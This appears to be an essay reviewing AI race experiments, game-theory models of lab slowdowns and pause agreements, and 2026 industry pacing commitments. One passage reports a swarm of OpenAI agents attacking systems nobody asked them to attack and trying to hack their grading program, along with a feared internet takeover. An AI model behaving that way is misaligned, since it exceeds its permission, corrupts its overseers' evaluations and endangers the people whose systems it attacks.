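In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the original model, published an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each person played a company racing against one other participant, with the payoffs in the first table. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had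 advanced further won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

The winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

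A typical race of nine rounds paid at most about 22 units before the prize, so this was a short race in Han and colleagues' sense. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%. If the rival is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win by half a step. It carries a 10% chance of a setback and is worth 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. If the rival is always unsafe, matching it in every round is worth only about 7, because a tie exposes both players to the full 90% risk. Deliberately losing by half a step, by starting safe and then copying the rival, is worth almost 17.

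At a maximum risk of 60%, matching an unsafe rival is worth 27, so a player does better by matching. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who copy successful strategies. When those players responded strongly to earnings, they were almost always unsafe at maximum risks of 10% and 60%, and almost never at 90%.

People behaved very differently. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The simulation fitted these results best when its players hardly responded to earnings, so the results only weakly support the theory behind it.

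The researchers found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, a comparison they had planned before collecting the data. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. That group was about 8 points more unsafe, but it also had a different mix of nationalities. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

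Personal attitudes to risk didn't predict behaviour either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. The odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. A player who chose it half the time after a safe move would choose it 70% of the time after an unsafe one. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout the race, and there the effect was less than half as large and only marginally significant. Players were paired at random, so partners probably became alike by playing each other, but perhaps gradually over the whole race rather than from one move to the next.

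The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is the least certain. When both players have just chosen safe development, a player one full step behind is more likely to choose unsafe development next than a player who is level (about 57% versus 50%). This difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. When both players have just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect is slightly reversed. The researchers found this pattern by exploring the data after their planned comparisons had failed, so another experiment needs to test it before anyone relies on it.

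### AI models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player race, each playing against copies of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han were again among the researchers.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
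| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The paper describes all seven as frontier models, but five of them are small or cheap versions, so the results provide little evidence about the most capable systems.

Some models responded to danger much more than people did. Gemini-3-Flash was unsafe 100% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, but 54% of the time at 90%. Claude Opus 5 was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of 33% suggests it was also safe at the middle level. This pattern earns the most for two players who behave identically, because both earn more by being safe once the risk passes about 13%. GPT-5-nano was rarely unsafe at any risk level.

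GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people but played differently. When Pham and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was much closer to people on this measure, at 51%, although it was unsafe less than half as often as they were.

People also varied more in how they played than any single model did across its runs. A computer program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it compares 340 different people with 60 runs of a single model. A lab using a language model to predict how rivals will behave should still be cautious, since its predictions may leave out most of what rivals could do.

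Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised the AI models' share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A person's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference, but the two results aren't really comparable, because the description works as an instruction to the model.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but without the same test we can't tell how much of their play was strategic.

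### Races with three to five AI models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Adding players did not steadily increase unsafe development. But the table doesn't isolate the effect of extra competitors, because more players also had to share the same 4 units per round. If everyone is safe, each player earns 0.33 per round with three players and loses 0.2 with five.

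GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it was behind, choosing unsafe development 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. But when Pham and colleagues described its executive as bold, it chose unsafe development more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). They suspect this is because unsafe development moves a player forward faster, so players who reach the lead are often those who were already taking risks. The same problem makes it hard to measure how falling behind affects people. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

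### Role-playing companies and governments

*Intelligence Rising* is a much richer game, in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort among AI projects and choose up to two policy actions of any kind, some of them secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

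The companies usually raced each other. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often put off their own safety research until the most advanced AI was close. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement.

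In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to delay because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Some teams had paused before anyone reached that level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often led to better outcomes.

The refusal to delay is striking because many players knew about AI risk, and in at least ten games most players worked in AI development or governance. But the choice came near the end of the game, when a team that waited might never get another turn. People playing a company may also act as they think companies behave, rather than as they would if they ran one.

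The evidence that pausing helps is weaker. The facilitators designed the game, decided how most actions turned out and wrote the paper, so a good result after a pause partly reflects their beliefs about AI. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one privately whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given players the idea. The facilitators filled in their standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the account relies on memory.

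### What can these games say about labs and governments?

The prize in the human experiment was £2, and choosing unsafe over safe development in any round added less than 3p to a player's earnings, not counting the prize. A participant could reasonably gamble for fun, whereas the head of a lab could lose a company. Larger stakes might make people more careful or more determined to win, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Participants also decided alone, within two minutes. A lab or government has boards, lawyers and safety staff who can object, though they may also push for speed.

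The fixed payoffs are a bigger problem than the sample. Players knew the exact chance of a setback, while labs and governments disagree widely about the danger. Players also saw every rival's move right after each round, and they couldn't talk, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work. The setback hit only the winner, which gave players a reason to hold back that they would not have had in a shared disaster like the one in Tan's model. It is therefore a bad sign that people played unsafely more than half the time even when the risk was mostly their own, though a £2 game is limited evidence.

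The clearest recurring finding about people is that more danger does little to slow a race. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference among online players, and players of *Intelligence Rising* deployed their most advanced AI despite safety concerns. But several language models played much more safely as the risk rose.

People also respond to what their rivals do. Online, they tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, and company teams raced one another in the simulation games. Claude Sonnet 5 may do the same, but playing against a copy of itself is a poor test because both copies tend to make the same choices anyway. A lab that could show rivals it was being careful might therefore get some restraint in return, at least from people, though none of these studies tested that directly.

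There is less support for the idea that falling behind makes players reckless, which some theories predict for capable and hostile laggards. The online effect was small and fragile, and GPT-5-nano's effect reversed when the description changed. The attacks in *Intelligence Rising* fit the idea better, but those players were trying to stop a rival, not cutting corners on their own safety work. The agreement between the online studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a game and two researchers.

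## Can a leader slow down without losing its lead?

A lead gives a lab time to spend on safety. If the lab is three months ahead, it can test its new model for two extra months and still release first. But its lead is then only one month. If the next model also needs two extra months of testing and the rival doesn't slow down, the lab releases second.

How long a lab can slow down without losing its lead depends on who else slows down. According to Parekh, Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that leading US labs are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese labs by no more than six to twelve months. A US lab that slows alone therefore has a few months before another US lab passes it. If all the US labs slowed together, they might have up to a year before a Chinese lab caught up, or longer if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying them.

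### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise, since dropped, to pause training if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered both development and deployment.

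Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company argued the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in its July version.

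Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but a promise to pause matters most when rivals keep going, which is when Anthropic no longer wants to be bound. The argument also assumes that the lab that pauses is safer than those that don't. Tan found that the heads of several labs, including Anthropic's, seem to believe this about their own lab.

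### Amodei's plan and its critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

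His plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

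Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can teach them more, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he's right, a lab benefits more from its lead if it waits to slow down until its models are useful to study, as long as it does so before the danger arrives.

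According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed to the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all four companies, disagreed. Washington then called the plan a hoax.

Several critics think the plan protects the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that Liu Shaoshan, a director at a Shenzhen AI institute, thinks Anthropic may want protection from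 Chinese open-source models.

A slowdown that keeps everyone in their present order benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI, but Altman and Musk also supported the plan, which makes it less likely that the plan serves only Anthropic. Their support doesn't answer the charge that the plan would protect all the big labs from newcomers, who would need to grow faster than the limits allow.

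Critics disagree about what the plan would mean for China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it would give away the American lead. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, and asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and every other source of national strength. Another of his questions is how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants for the United States. A safety plan therefore can't consist only of staying ahead, even though a Chinese lead could still be harmful.

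### Gan's three racing labs

Gan studied how much difference it would make if labs slowed together, using the model of three competing labs in which the commercial prize caused much of their hurry. The model covers the "takeoff period" from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Each lab puts a fixed share of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A disaster at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

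As in Gan's work on dividing compute, cutting research slows a lab much less than in proportion, partly because its supply of chips doubles every six months. If a lab puts x% of its compute into capability research, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x).

At 50%, the right-hand side is 2.83 and T is 18 months. At 0.06%, it is about 54 and T is 69 months. By month 69, the lab has about 2,900 times as many chips as it started with, so even 0.06% of them is more than three times the number a racing lab used for research at the beginning.

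| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but being early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs compete for the prize, but count all the danger from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
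| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If every lab also put 25% of its compute into safety research, the common rule would reduce the chance of disaster to about 4%.

The middle rows show the two reasons for haste separately. Under the common rule, impatience is the only reason to hurry, so the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab choosing for itself counts only its third of the danger, which triples that threshold to 0.0075. The prize raises the threshold by another 0.075, because a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

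The prize's share of the blame depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule brings. If the labs already count all the danger they create, the risk is 33% before the prize is removed, and removing it accounts for only the last 39% of the improvement. Gan's overall figure of 65% is the average of these two shares. The effects are hard to separate because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

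More competitors make the race faster in this model. Going from two labs to four raises research's share of compute from 11% to 95% and the risk from 53% to 81%.

### One lab slowing alone

If one lab alone adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. The lab that slowed arrives about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%. A milder cut by one lab is no more efficient. If one lab cuts research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

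In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab would be worth without it. Otherwise they speed up. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that value for rivals to slow down, and Gan set it at exactly three times. The model therefore doesn't show whether a small unilateral slowdown would spread. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were more hopeful that rivals would follow a lab that could credibly commit to moving slowly.

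Even so, risk falls to 57% when one lab slows alone, which seems to contradict Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge. But about four-fifths of that fall comes from the lab's own research becoming less dangerous, and only a fifth from its rivals slowing. Gan assumes that all three labs are equally dangerous. A lab much safer than the others would have much less danger to remove by slowing.

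A pause would make the world less safe only if the lab's absence from the frontier also did harm. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would, because a leading lab can get others to adopt better practices, which spread as labs compete for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has an obvious interest in the answer.

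### Full openness, lower risk and where the model fails

Gan's ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, would slow the labs to the same 0.06% pace as the common rule. Late publication would bring back part of the race, because a lab that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, which raises its odds against each rival by about 25%.

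If racing carries a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%, a common rule still helps, but much less. It lowers the risk to 3.8% and lengthens the takeoff period to about 48 months. The labs then rush more because each disregards the danger to the others than because each wants the prize.

These results describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are again the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the size of the prize and the discount rate are Gan's assumptions. The 69 months also require the supply of chips to keep doubling every six months for almost six years. The model probably exaggerates how far the labs would go in either direction, because their payoffs exclude revenue from customers during the takeoff period.

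The calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. No strength of contest then makes 50% research an equilibrium, because each month at a dangerous level carries so much risk that labs have more reason to rush through it. The calibration also fails if the chance of disaster is below about 12%, because impatience and disregard for the other labs would push research above 50% even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10% for this chance, which would rule out using this model to blame the race on the prize, although those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

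### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

A regulator could cap the risk of disaster instead of the amount of research, and also limit how long the cap may delay development, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can meet both limits. The ceiling is about a 1% chance of disaster per month, and the deadline allows each stage of development to arrive up to 12 months late.

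In the same scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If all compute went into safety, this would take 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress. The whole period may last 30 months (18 plus 12), so both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed.

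That minimum leaves no compute for building the AI, but the lab can get close to it by spending its first months entirely on safety research and then following the full-speed schedule. After a year's wait it has four times as many chips, so research that would have taken 50% of its chips a year earlier takes only 12.5%, and the rest can go to safety. This plan requires safety research to be at least about 69% as productive as assumed. Even at that level, it cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 8%.

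This would deprive customers of 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. No lab with Anthropic's expenses could survive those two years without outside funding. If safety research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning is enough, and customers lose only 4.1% of the value.

Nobody knows how productive safety research is. If its productivity is below 57%, any rule would lead to either more danger or a longer delay, and the regulator would have to choose between them. It would therefore be valuable to measure safety progress before writing such a rule.

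### Spending a lead over a foreign rival

The 12-month deadline comes from an estimate of how long a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. That catch-up time can be much longer than the lead. Suppose a follower is 40 points behind, and each month it gains 1 point from its own research and copies 10% of the gap. It is then moving at 5 points a month, which puts it 8 months behind. But if the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it needs about 16 months to draw level.

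Gan (2026) uses this effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If both countries race, the chance of a disaster somewhere is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety, that chance falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. On these numbers, a leader that pauses alone until the follower catches up can get most of the benefit of a joint pause.

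But this assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for instance by using its AI for defence. If the follower's system remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, even a joint 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79%, compared with 7% under the first assumption.

A foreign rival also rules out the slowest version of the common rule. At 0.06% research, the leading country would fall behind after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until it finishes, it needs at least 0.85% research, which leaves the global risk at 72%. A mix of 5% capability research and 25% safety research lowers that risk to 41%.

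Some domestic rules increase global risk. For example, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly late in development, when systems are most powerful, which gives a less careful rival time to catch up.

### Why an agreement between states runs out of time

A joint pause lets both countries stop for longer than the leader could alone, but each can gain by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors detect the cheating early enough, the other country restarts and both get 1. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

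Inspections must be better when the other country has less time to respond. With 12 months, inspectors need to discover cheating at a rate of about 3.2% a month. With six months, they need twice that rate. Better inspections cost more, and since pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for a rate above 5.6%. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of discovering cheating.

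The time available shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI improves. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so the later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it can catch up.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed, per month | Would both pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% | Yes |
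| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation is then safer and worth more. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement is also ruled out if the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months.

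More danger doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier. When Gan used the scenario's own 80% risk from a race, racing was so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating preferred to keep waiting. Its threat to restart therefore wasn't believable, and no amount of inspection could deter cheating. The threat became believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement still failed after 10.4 months.

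The exact dates mean little because no evidence supports the payoffs used to calculate them. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the main example the original leader still finishes first. But the basic problem would remain under many other assumptions, so a pause agreement should probably limit chips as well as research. If neither side could add compute, the time to catch up would stop falling. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any date in the table, with inspectors counting chips. Whether that pause could last may depend on whether the inspectors also stop the number of chips from growing.

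### What the labs have agreed to

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

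Gan concludes that the audits won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. They could reduce risk if they led to more safety work. But even if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs in the model would raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk to 63% if labs kept the same pace, but they race faster and the risk ends up at 66%. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of risk compensation between states.

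Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. In November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It may grow if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

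If the delay made Anthropic arrive six weeks behind two otherwise level rivals, its chance of winning the prize in Gan's model would fall from 33% to 31%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped on the news. A short delay apparently does a leader little harm, though this is weak evidence about a delay long enough to transform its safety work.

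Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. The wait addresses the danger of private use more directly than delaying a public release does, but 14 days is very short. Parekh writes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project gives nine months as an example. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its earlier pledge.

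OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and to pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. Their essay names no outside body to check this.

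Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggests setting the limits by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model, after its initial training, predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who prefers it to counting compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

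Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, as we would expect if OpenAI built both on the same base model, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. Labs that reached a limit on loss could therefore keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one lab doesn't mean the same as 0.8 at another.

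Some progress could escape such a limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading labs, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a much larger slowdown than a six-week delay. But Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to these labs, especially under a cap, which would give them a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

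Gan's common rule would instead limit the share of compute that goes into capability research, including reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee it. A rule based on those figures would be harder to escape by switching methods. But labs could still relabel capability research as safety work, so the evaluators now working inside them would have to check what each project is for.
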